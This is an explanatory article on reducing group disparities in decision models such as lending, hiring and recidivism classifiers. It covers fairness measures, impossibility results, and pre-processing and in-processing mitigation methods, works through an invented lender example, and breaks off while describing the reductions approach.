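# Reducing group disparities in decision models before deployment: methods, accuracy costs and transfer across cultures

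## Group disparities in decision models and how they are measured

A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output decides, or strongly influences, how an institution treats a person. Banks use such models to approve loans, employers to shortlist applicants, and courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Most are classifiers, which output yes or no, and their results often differ between groups. A model may accept a smaller share of women than of men, or wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones. The characteristics that define such groups (race, sex, nationality, caste) are called protected attributes. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on how to reduce these disparities before a model is deployed. Anyone who applies the methods must first choose which disparity to reduce, which is difficult because the usual measures conflict.

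### How a score becomes a decision

A typical decision model produces a score, the estimated probability that a person has the outcome in question. Whoever runs the model picks a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. In courts and hospitals, a human often makes the final decision after seeing the score.

Two rates describe the effect of a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of real positives, such as people who would repay a loan, that the model classifies as positive. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives, such as people who would default, that it also classifies as positive. Lowering the threshold raises both. A threshold of 0.5 gives the most correct decisions if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but often they aren't. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is from 2.6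 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 lowers the break-even threshold to about 0.28, and a ratio of 15 lowers it to about 0.06.

An invented lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 each from groups A and B. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 300 would, so the groups' base rates of repayment are 60% and 30%. A credit score sorts applicants into high, middle and low bands, and it works equally well in both groups. Of the people who would repay, 60% land in the high band, 30% in the middle and 10% in the low. Of those who would default, 10% land in the high band, 30% in the middle and 60% in the low. The lender's model uses the band and a second feature, such as a postcode, that reveals the applicant's group.

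| Band | A: would repay | A: would default | A: share repaying | B: would repay | B: would default | B: share repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 360 | 40 | 90% | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| Middle | 180 | 120 | 60% | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Low | 60 | 240 | 20% | 30 | 420 | 7% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The share of applicants who repay in each band and group is the best estimate of the probability of repayment that these two inputs allow. With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts the high band in both groups but the middle band only in A. It therefore accepts 70% of applicants from A and 25% from B. It gets 780 decisions right in A and 810 in B, an overall accuracy of 79.5%, and no other rule using the same inputs does better. Researchers use a model like this, trained only for accuracy, as the unconstrained baseline against which they compare any correction.

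### Where disparities come from

The lender's data have no faults. The bands work equally well in both groups and "would repay" is true by stipulation, so the whole gap comes from the base rates. Group B may repay less often because of low wages or a history of bad loan terms. Either could produce the same 30%, and the model could not distinguish between them. Real data add faults of their own, and *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) lists many of them.

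Unrepresentative samples are the best-known source of group disparities. Training minimises average error, so a model fits the people who make up most of its data and can fit everyone else badly. Barr and colleagues attribute the failure of Amazon's recruitment tool, which favoured male candidates, to the small number of women among the applicants in its training set. Missing data can have a similar effect. Members of a protected group may withhold information they fear could be used against them, and an analyst who then drops the incomplete column also discards the information that some of them did provide.

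A feature can also predict less well for one group than for another because it measures something different in each. Men on average under-report pain compared with women, so the same answer on a hospital questionnaire may not reflect the same condition. Pooling groups causes a related problem. Women have lower average incomes than men and reoffend less, so comparing the group averages would suggest that people with higher incomes reoffend more, although among individuals they most likely reoffend less.

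Labels are the most troublesome source of disparity, because they often record what an official did rather than what the person did. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes the recidivism label as future arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data encode redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An ordinary accuracy test cannot expose bad labels because it uses the same labels, so a model that faithfully reproduces a prejudiced loan officer's decisions will appear highly accurate.

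### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Removing race or sex from the data before training a model is called "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss this approach because other features usually carry the same information. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy. If the invented lender deletes the column marked "group", the postcode remains as a proxy. The training data still show that middle-band applicants from B's postcodes mostly default, so the trained model makes the same 2,000 decisions as before.

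Proxies are rarely that obvious, and several weak ones can combine into a strong one. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an advertising network that used browsing history, location and shopping habits to sort web visitors into 66 segments, one of them named "White Picket Fences". A credit card company used the segments to choose which card to offer each visitor. A system like this can steer minority customers towards worse offers without using race as an input.

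Modelers could in principle delete the proxies too, but proxies often carry real information about the outcome. Barr and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which models underestimated reoffending by as much as 50% when they left out conviction rates and time served. Blindness also has a practical drawback, because nobody can measure a disparity without a record of who belongs to which group.

### The measures

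Every measure below compares two groups on a rate that can be computed using only each person's group, the decision made about them and their true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they don't depend on which features the model used or why.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the model accepts every group at the same rate. For groups A and B, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B), where Ŷ is the decision and G is the group. The lender's model does not satisfy this condition because it accepts 70% of group A and 25% of group B, a gap of 45 percentage points.

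The impact ratio makes the same comparison by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Here it is 25/70, or 0.36. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 in hiring is a reason to look closer. The Guidelines are losing their official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) held that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute behind them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, then sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, from the less established outlet TrustList, dates the commission's vote for rescission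 to 8 December 2026. Fairness audits still use 0.8 as a conventional cut-off, whatever its legal force.

The main weakness of demographic parity and the impact ratio is that they don't measure whether decisions were right. The lender could reach perfect parity by keeping its 700 loans in A and granting 700 in B by lottery, but about 490 of the loans in B would go to people who default. A lender with perfect foresight would accept 60% of A and 30% of B, and its impact ratio of 0.5 would fail the four-fifths test even though every decision was correct. Leaving outcomes out is an advantage when the recorded outcomes are unreliable. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity in that case, but warns that it misleads when base rates differ. The two situations can look identical in the data, because a base rate of 30% may reflect real defaults or bad records.

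Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The lender's model doesn't meet this requirement, because it accepts 540 of the 600 repayers in A (90%) but only 180 of the 300 in B (60%).

Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The model accepts 160 of A's 400 defaulters (40%) and 70 of B's 700 (10%), so both rates differ by 30 points between the groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds but may not satisfy demographic parity.

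Predictive parity holds when the lender's acceptances are correct equally often in every group. Of the 700 people accepted in A, 540 would repay (77%), as would 180 of the 250 accepted in B (72%). These rates are close to parity, so someone who cared only about this measure might leave the model alone, even though its impact ratio is less than half the official benchmark.

Calibration is closely related to predictive parity but applies to the score instead of the decision. It requires that, among people with a given score, the same share turn out positive in every group. The lender's estimates are perfectly calibrated, since 72% of people with a score of 0.72 repay. The predictive values still differ by five points, because A's accepted applicants come from two bands, with repayment rates of 90% and 60%, while B's all come from one band at 72%. Chouldechova makes the general point that a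 calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular threshold.

People tend to forget that all these figures are estimates when they come from a sample. With 300 repayers in B, the standard error of a 60% true positive rate is just under 3 points, so a 30-point gap is plainly real. With 20 repayers, it would be 11 points. Ferrara shows that audits of small groups, such as older women of one ethnic minority, often flag violations that are only noise, while fixed cut-offs miss real disparities in large groups. Ferrara proposes a statistical test suited to the size of each group, which also shows when there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

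### Why the measures conflict

The conflict came to light through COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. (Here a yes means "high risk" and is bad for the person.) In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both races. Both claims were correct, because ProPublica had measured false positive rates and Northpointe had measured predictive parity.

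Chouldechova showed that this outcome was unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its predictive value, the share of yeses that are right. Among the people who get a yes, true positives make up a fraction p × TPR of the whole group and false positives a fraction (1 − p) × FPR. The second divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives

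$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot TPR$$

The formula follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any classifier, human or machine. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the classifier makes no false positives or identifies no true positives. In the Florida data behind the dispute, which covered 6,150 defendants, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. At equal predictive values and true positive rates, black defendants' false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The true positive rate was also higher for black defendants, which raised the ratio further.

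For the lender, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B, so equal predictive values and true positive rates would make the false positive rate in A 3.5 times as high as in B. If the lender instead accepts the high and middle bands in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40% in each. But the predictive value stays at 77% in A and drops to 49% in B, where 280 of the 550 accepted applicants default. Demographic parity still fails, with acceptance rates of 70% in A and 55% in B. When base rates differ, a model with equal error rates cannot have equal acceptance rates unless it accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate, and such a model does not help the lender tell them apart.

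Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They combined calibration with two "balance" conditions: the average score of real positives must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of real negatives. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A calibrated score averages to the base rate p, so if positives average x and negatives average y in both groups, then p = px + (1 − p)y, or p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must match unless x is 1 and y is 0. The lender's calibrated scores violate both balance conditions. People who would repay average 0.74 in A and 0.53 in B, and people who would default average 0.39 in A and 0.20 in B.

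Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. When base rates differ modestly, the violations can be modest too, so the conflict between the conditions is greatest where base rates differ most.

Which measure should take priority depends on how a mistake affects the person being judged. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy with one penalty for low-risk defendants and a longer one for high-risk defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected extra punishment for belonging to the worse-treated group is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. This is a strong argument for equal error rates in criminal justice. The argument for calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, is that if the same score stands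 for different risks in two groups, the official who reads it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. For example, a loan officer who noticed that half of group B's approved borrowers default would soon start to doubt approvals in that group.

After choosing a measure, a developer can act on it at three stages of building a model. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling or reweighting past cases. In-processing changes the training so that the model is optimised for both accuracy and a smaller disparity. Post-processing leaves the trained model as it is and adjusts its scores, thresholds or decisions. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on such methods for tabular data and found in-processing the most popular, with 212 publications against 123 for pre-processing and 56 for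 post-processing; 70 publications used more than one type. Pre-processing requires control over the data, in-processing requires control over the training, and post-processing requires only the finished model's outputs and each person's group.

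## Changing the training data

The crudest form of pre-processing deletes the protected attribute, and sometimes the features most closely correlated with it. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tried this on the Census Income dataset, often called Adult, which contains the records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree trained on all the columns predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Without the sex column, the gap was 16.7 points. Also dropping correlated columns shrank the gap but reduced accuracy. Methods that discard less information keep the columns and weaken the link between group and outcome in other ways.

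### Reweighing

Reweighing changes no record. It gives each training case a weight, and an error on a case with weight 1.5 costs the model one and a half times as much during training as an error on a case with weight 1. Kamiran and Calders choose the weights so that group and outcome are statistically independent in the weighted data. For a person in group a with outcome y, the weight is

$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

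Each combination of group and outcome is weighted by the share of the data it would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. Half of the hypothetical lender's applicants belong to A and 45% of all applicants would repay, so A's repayers would make up 22.5% of the data if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so their weight is 0.75. A's defaulters get a weight of 1.375, B's repayers 1.5 and B's defaulters 0.79.

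After weighting, each group counts as 450 repayers and 550 defaulters. In both groups, the share repaying is now 83% in the high band, 45% in the middle and 12% in the low, so the postcode no longer helps predict repayment. With a threshold of 0.5, the retrained model accepts only applicants in the high band.

On the real applicants, this rule accepts 40% of A and 25% of B. It satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in each group, but the impact ratio rises only from 0.36 to 0.63. Accuracy drops from 79.5% to 76.5%. Nobody in B gains a loan. The only change is that 300 people in A's middle band lose theirs, including 180 who would have repaid.

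Independence in the training data doesn't produce equal acceptance in deployment, because the weights exist only during training. The model accepts 32.5% of each group in the weighted data, but every applicant counts once when the lender uses it. Reweighing reduces the weight of A's repayers without changing their features, so 60% of them are still in the high band. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its true base rate. That gives 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% for A and 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% for B.

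The equal error rates also depend on the assumption that the bands separate repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups. If the score separated them less well in group B, the same weights would leave a gap in error rates as well.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data to the same proportions. For the lender, this means drawing 450 repayers and 550 defaulters from each group. They can draw at random, or duplicate and delete the cases nearest the borderline between yes and no, a variant they call preferential sampling. Reweighing is the simplest of the pre-processing methods, and the city of Amsterdam chose it for a welfare model.

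### Relabelling

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", edits the outcomes. They first train a ranker, an ordinary model that scores each case for its chance of a positive outcome. They then flip the highest-scoring negatives in the disadvantaged group to positive, and the same number of lowest-scoring positives in the other group to negative. These are the labels the ranker finds least convincing, so changing them should do the least harm to accuracy. The number of pairs to flip is

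$$M = \frac{(p_A - p_B)\, n_A\, n_B}{n}$$

where p is a group's base rate, n with a subscript its size, and n the total. For the lender, M = 0.30 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 150.

The 150 promotions in B cover all 70 defaulters in the high band and 80 in the middle band. The 150 demotions in A cover all 60 repayers in the low band and 90 in the middle band. Both groups now have a recorded repayment rate of 45%. But the recorded rate in B's middle band is now 57%, so a model trained on these records accepts the middle and high bands in B and only the high band in A. It accepts 55% of B and 40% of A, with an accuracy of 70.5%, so the gap has reversed and now favours B. This is partly because the bands are coarse, and the model must accept or refuse all 300 people in B's middle band together.

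In small datasets, rounding alone can cause overshoot. The online tutorial *Pre-processing Algorithms* works through ten cases in which five of six citizens and one of four non-citizens have a positive label. The formula gives 1.4 pairs of labels to change. Rounding up to two leaves three of the six citizens and three of the four non-citizens with a positive label.

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, note that researchers consider pre-processing intrusive because it changes the dataset. Relabelling is the clearest example. If the recorded defaults are real, relabelling has made 300 of the lender's 2,000 training records false. If a prejudiced official produced the labels, some flips may make them more accurate, but the procedure selects cases by their score, without evidence of which decisions were prejudiced.

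Waller and colleagues also describe a refinement by Žliobaitė and colleagues that removes only the part of a gap that a legitimate feature cannot explain. The explained part is

$$D_{expl} = \sum_e \left[P(e \mid A) - P(e \mid B)\right] P^*(+ \mid e)$$

where e runs over the values of the legitimate feature and P* is the average of the two groups' positive rates at that value. If the lender treats the credit band as legitimate, the band explains about 10 of the 30 points between the groups' repayment rates, and the method would relabel only enough cases to remove the other 20. Somebody has to decide which features qualify. For a model of salaries, Waller and colleagues suggest that working hours might, while being a husband or a wife should not.

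### Repairing the features

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman and colleagues (2014) change the features but not the outcomes. For each feature, their method, now usually known as the disparate impact remover, finds each person's rank within their own group. It then replaces the person's value with the median of the groups' values at that rank, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

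In their illustration with invented test scores, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the repaired scores have the same distribution in both groups. A developer who finds this too drastic can move each score only part of the way. At half repair, the woman would get 687.5 and the man 562.5.

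In the lender's data, an applicant at the 70th percentile of group A is in the high band, where 90% repay, while an applicant at the 70th percentile of group B is in the middle band, where 30% repay. Full repair gives these two applicants the same value. This corrects the data if the original difference came from a biased test, but if it came from real differences in repayment, it removes information the lender needs.

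Repair reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model classified correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. On the census data, full repair lowered this figure from about 74% to 72%. On a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, divided into young and old at age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired model was no better than random guessing.

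The repair also needs features with a natural order, such as income. Feldman and colleagues dropped features without one, such as occupation, before they began. Because the method treats each feature separately, a combination of features can still reveal which group a person belongs to. For example, two features may each have the same distribution in both groups but be correlated with each other in only one group.

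Feldman and colleagues therefore pair the repair with a test of how well anyone can guess the group from the remaining features. They prove that if a model breaks the four-fifths rule, there must be a way to guess the group with an average error across the two groups of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the model accepts. For β = 25%, the limit is 46.9%. If even the best possible method of guessing has a higher error, no model built on those features can break the rule at that acceptance rate. In practice, it is hard to know whether one has found the best possible method.

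A simpler relative, the correlation remover in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, fits a linear regression of each feature on the protected attribute and keeps only the part the regression doesn't explain. With two groups, this shifts both averages to the same value. In the test-score example, with equal numbers of men and women, both groups would average 475 but keep their original spreads. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 625 would then admit about 7% of women and 0.1% of men. The linear correlation between sex and score is zero, but a threshold or any non-linear model can still pick up the difference in spread.

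### Learned representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each record with a new description that reveals as little as possible about the person's group. The description consists of prototypes, artificial people who each stand for a cluster of real ones. A person with features x joins prototype k with probability

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

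where v is a prototype's position and d is a distance, so nearby prototypes are the likeliest. An optimiser moves the prototypes around in pursuit of three aims. Members of both groups should land on each prototype equally often, the prototypes should preserve as much as possible of the original features, and they should still predict the outcome. The first aim conflicts with the other two wherever group and outcome are related.

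This approach is attractive because one party can prepare the representation and another can build a model on it. Slides from a retrospective talk at the machine-learning conference ICML assign these jobs to "society" and a "vendor". In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) also assume that third parties will use the data, for purposes nobody knows in advance. They train one network to produce the representation and a second, the adversary, to guess the group from it. The first network is also trained to make the adversary guess wrong. By changing the adversary's objective, they can aim at demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity, and they found this choice crucial to the fairness of the predictions.

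If a description held no information about the group, every rule that used only the description would accept both groups at the same rate, including rules written later. In practice, descriptions only come close to this. If one adversary fails to predict the group from a description, that is little evidence that a stronger one would also fail. A vendor who adds a postcode to the description also puts information about the group back in.

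### Optimized pre-processing

Relabelling, feature repair and learned representations change people's records without a limit on how far any one person may move. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, add that limit. They look for a randomised rule that turns each person's features and outcome into new ones, and they choose the rule that keeps the overall dataset as close as possible to the original under two constraints:

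- the rates of the transformed outcome in any two groups (or in each group and a chosen target) may differ by at most a set proportion ε;
- the expected change to any single person's record, measured by penalties the developer sets, may not exceed a budget c.

Without the budget, the developer could replace every person's record with a random draw from the whole population. Outcomes would then be independent of group and the overall distribution would stay the same, but the new records would have no connection to the original ones.

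Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 of the COMPAS records, with race and sex as protected attributes. They set penalties that nearly ruled out recording a reoffence for someone who had none, or moving anyone by more than one category of age or prior offences. With ε at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the recorded reoffending rate fell from 59% to 40% for black men and from 43% to 40% for white men, while the rates for black and white women stayed at 39% and 37%. The transformation therefore removed the recorded reoffence of nearly a third of the black men who had one. When they halved the budget, no solution could bring the group rates within about 20% of each other.

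New cases must go through the transformation too, because the model was trained on transformed features. The transformation uses the person's group. Calmon and colleagues let the final model use the group too, and they concede that such a model may count as disparate treatment, the explicit use of a protected attribute that US law restricts. If the final model does not use the group, their guarantee about its outcomes generally no longer holds, and restoring it requires an extra condition that makes the optimisation much harder. The transformation is also randomised, and *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that a loan applicant could get a different answer from a randomised method by applying again.

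### Synthetic cases and recoded groups

Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic people to the data until all four combinations of group and outcome are equally large. It builds on SMOTE, a standard technique that creates each new case somewhere between a real case and a similar one of the same kind. The lender's largest combination is B's 700 defaulters, so the method would add 400 repayers to B, and 100 repayers and 300 defaulters to A. Half of each group would then appear to repay. The true overall rate is 45%, so the new data would make lending look slightly safer than it is.

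Balancing the training data on one attribute can also widen the disparity on another. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on five datasets with two protected attributes each. When they used Fair-SMOTE to balance the data on one attribute, the gap in acceptance rates on the other grew by 97% on average. A developer who balanced a dataset by sex could therefore nearly double the disparity by race without noticing.

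Their own method, correlation tuning, from December 2025, changes only the protected attribute. It takes randomly chosen people from the advantaged group who have the good outcome and records them as members of the other group, until the correlation between group and outcome is zero. Let n₁₁ and n₁₀ be the advantaged group's good and bad outcomes, and n₀₁ and n₀₀ the other group's. Setting the correlation to zero after moving k people gives

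$$k = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{n_{00} + n_{10}}$$

The lender would relabel about 273 of group A's 600 repayers as members of group B, giving both groups a repayment rate of 45%. Across 60 combinations of task and model type, Xiao and colleagues report that this method raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 17% on average and cut the acceptance gap by 57%, with little loss of overall accuracy. Results for the untreated attribute hardly changed.

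The method works only if the model uses the protected attribute as an input. If the lender deletes the group column and trains on band and postcode, recoding the column does not change the model's decisions. Xiao and colleagues recognise that proxies cause problems and offer a second version, which trains models with different amounts of recoding and keeps the amount with the best combined score for accuracy and disparity. Because this version adjusts the data according to how the trained models behave, it is slower and harder to classify as pre-processing or in-processing. So far they have tested both versions only on tabular data with two-valued protected attributes.

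### Any learner, but no guarantee

All of these methods let the developer use any learning algorithm afterwards. A statistics office could clean a dataset once and release it to many users. Reweighing, relabelling and synthetic balancing need each person's group only during training, so the finished model can make decisions without it.

Because these methods are independent of the learner, they don't control what it does with the cleaned data. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a model trained on such data is "likely" to discriminate less. On the census data, preferential sampling reduced the gap between men and women to 0.1 points for a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies people by the seven most similar cases, but only to 3.3 points for a decision tree. With relabelling, both the remaining gap and the accuracy increased as Kamiran and Calders raised the number of neighbours from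 1 to 19. A model that averages over many neighbours tends to smooth away a few changed labels, just as it smooths away noise.

Thresholds add to the uncertainty, because cleaning can equalise two groups' average outcomes without equalising the share of each group above the cut-off. This is how the lender's relabelled data produced a reversed gap. Feldman and colleagues' repair method comes with a proof about acceptance rates, but even this method sometimes overshot when the data were only partly repaired, and the model then favoured the minority. A developer has to measure the disparity in the final model's decisions on unaltered data.

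Waller and colleagues point out that many of the methods also handle only one protected attribute with two values. Feldman and colleagues can repair data for combined groups, such as white women and non-white men. On the census data, this lowered accuracy only slightly more than repairing for race or sex alone, whichever lowered it more. They suspect the dataset's size helped, since each subgroup was still large.

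### Choosing a better label

Sometimes the disparity comes from what the model predicts, and the best remedy is to predict something else. The standard example is from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted their future medical costs, which are easy to get from billing records.

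Health systems spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had poorer access to care. A black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Checking the cost predictions would not have exposed this, since black and white patients with the same score later had about the same costs. The disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients' health. They then trained models on other labels, and replacing total cost with the number of active chronic conditions raised the share of black patients in the highest-scoring 3% from 14% to 27%.

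Reweighing the cost data by race might also have narrowed the enrolment gap, but the model would still have ranked patients within each race by how much they cost. A better label improves the ranking, so it can improve both accuracy at the real task and equality of treatment.

Better labels are hard to find. Doctors can record chronic conditions only in patients they see, so a label based on those records probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care. The problem is harder for employers. Kamiran and Calders describe a job-matching service whose records count a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, so a model trained on them learns the company's past preferences. Job performance would be a more meaningful label, but it exists only for the people the company hired.

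## Building the constraint into training

Pre-processing does not control how a learning algorithm uses the cleaned data. In-processing does, because it changes the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how far a person's score is from their true outcome:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

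Here n is the number of training cases, x and y are a person's features and outcome, and f is the model, with adjustable parameters θ. An in-processing method also measures a disparity D(θ), such as the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. It then either limits the disparity or adds it to the loss:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\ \text{ subject to }\ |D(\theta)| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta\ L(\theta) + \lambda\,|D(\theta)|$$

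In the constrained form on the left, ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. In the penalised form on the right, the multiplier λ is how much extra loss the developer will accept to reduce the gap by one unit. Under reasonable conditions, each value of ε has a matching value of λ that produces the same model. However, a developer who sets ε doesn't know beforehand how much accuracy the model will lose, while one who sets λ doesn't know how large the gap will be.

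Suppose the invented lender minimises its error rate plus λ times the gap in acceptance rates, which starts at 45 points. Refusing A's middle band narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy. It removes 30 points of the gap and lowers accuracy by 3 points, or 0.1 for each point of the gap removed. To close the other 15 points, the lender must accept half of B's middle band, which lowers accuracy by another 3 points, or 0.2 for each point removed. Any λ below 0.1 therefore changes nothing, any λ between 0.1 and 0.2 leaves a gap of 15 points, and any λ above 0.2 removes the gap and lowers accuracy to 73.5%.

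Penalties can behave unpredictably on real data. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) found that a heavier penalty did not always reduce the disparity on a dataset of law students. They attribute this to the optimisation problem becoming harder to solve as the penalty grows. Explicit limits gave them steadier control but required slightly more computation per model.

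### Smooth substitutes for yes-or-no decisions

Most learning algorithms improve a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They cannot find such a direction for an acceptance rate, because a tiny change to the parameters usually moves nobody across the threshold and leaves the rate unchanged. When somebody does cross, the rate jumps. The impact ratio is also non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. Developers therefore replace the real rate with a smooth function that should rise and fall with it.

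Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the boundary between yes and no:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar z)\, d_\theta(x_i)\right| \le c$$

Here z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is its average, and d is the distance from the boundary, positive for a yes and negative for a no. This covariance is the difference between the two groups' average distances, multiplied by a constant that depends on the groups' sizes. When c is zero, the two averages must be equal. For linear models such as logistic regression, the constraint keeps the problem convex, so standard software can find the best solution. The finished model doesn't need data on anyone's group.

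Zafar and colleagues tested this on the Adult data and on records of 41,188 bank clients, used to predict who would take up a savings product. Tighter limits raised the impact ratio in both, often with a small loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, the constrained models moved some men from yes to no and some women from no to yes. On the bank data, they only moved members of the better-off group from yes to no, because that reduced accuracy less. Narrowing the gap in this way, without benefiting anyone in the worse-off group, is called levelling down.

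In response, Zafar and colleagues swapped the objective and the constraint, minimising the covariance while limiting how much the loss could rise above that of the unconstrained model. The developer can set this limit separately for each person, so that nobody in the better-off group loses a favourable decision. The resulting models were less accurate at the same impact ratio.

The covariance can miss a disparity because it depends on how far applicants are from the decision boundary, not just which side they are on. Suppose three of four applicants in group A are one unit above the boundary and the fourth is three units below it, and group B is the mirror image. Both groups have an average distance of zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model accepts 75% of A and 25% of B. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) gives a similar example with a real gap of 25 points, and an opposite example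 in which the real gap is zero but the substitute is 0.5. A limit on the substitute would rule out that second model even though it accepts both groups at the same rate. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed the link between covariance and impact ratio and could not derive it.

A better substitute is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which rises from 0 far below the boundary to 1 far above it, so no applicant can count as more than one acceptance. When Khatti and colleagues used the plain sigmoid to impose a minimum impact ratio, the trained models still fell well short of it. After they multiplied the distances by 50, which makes the curve nearly a step, the achieved ratios closely matched the requested ones. They also prove that if every applicant's value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap in the substitute is at most ε, the real gap in the training data is at most ε + γ.

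A steeper curve is flatter almost everywhere, which brings back the original problem. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) warns that too steep a curve makes training harder for this reason, although Khatti and colleagues did not have this trouble with their algorithm.

Tight control also makes it easy to constrain a model too much. On the Adult data, Khatti and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 81.4% with a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. When they also limited a second disparity measure, accuracy fell to 75.7%. Predicting a low income for everybody would do about as well, since roughly 76% of the people in the data have a low income.

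### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid substitutes and work with the real decision rates. They need only a learning algorithm that accepts weighted training cases, such as logistic regression or boosted decision trees. Their method treats training as a game between two players: an auditor, who sets prices on violations of the constraint, and a trainer, who fits classifiers. Each round has three steps:

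1. The auditor's prices determine the cost of a yes and the cost of a no for every training case.
2. The trainer turns these costs into weights and fits an ordinary classifier.
3. The auditor measures the classifier's decision rates in each group, multiplies each price by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation, and rescales the prices to keep their total under a cap.

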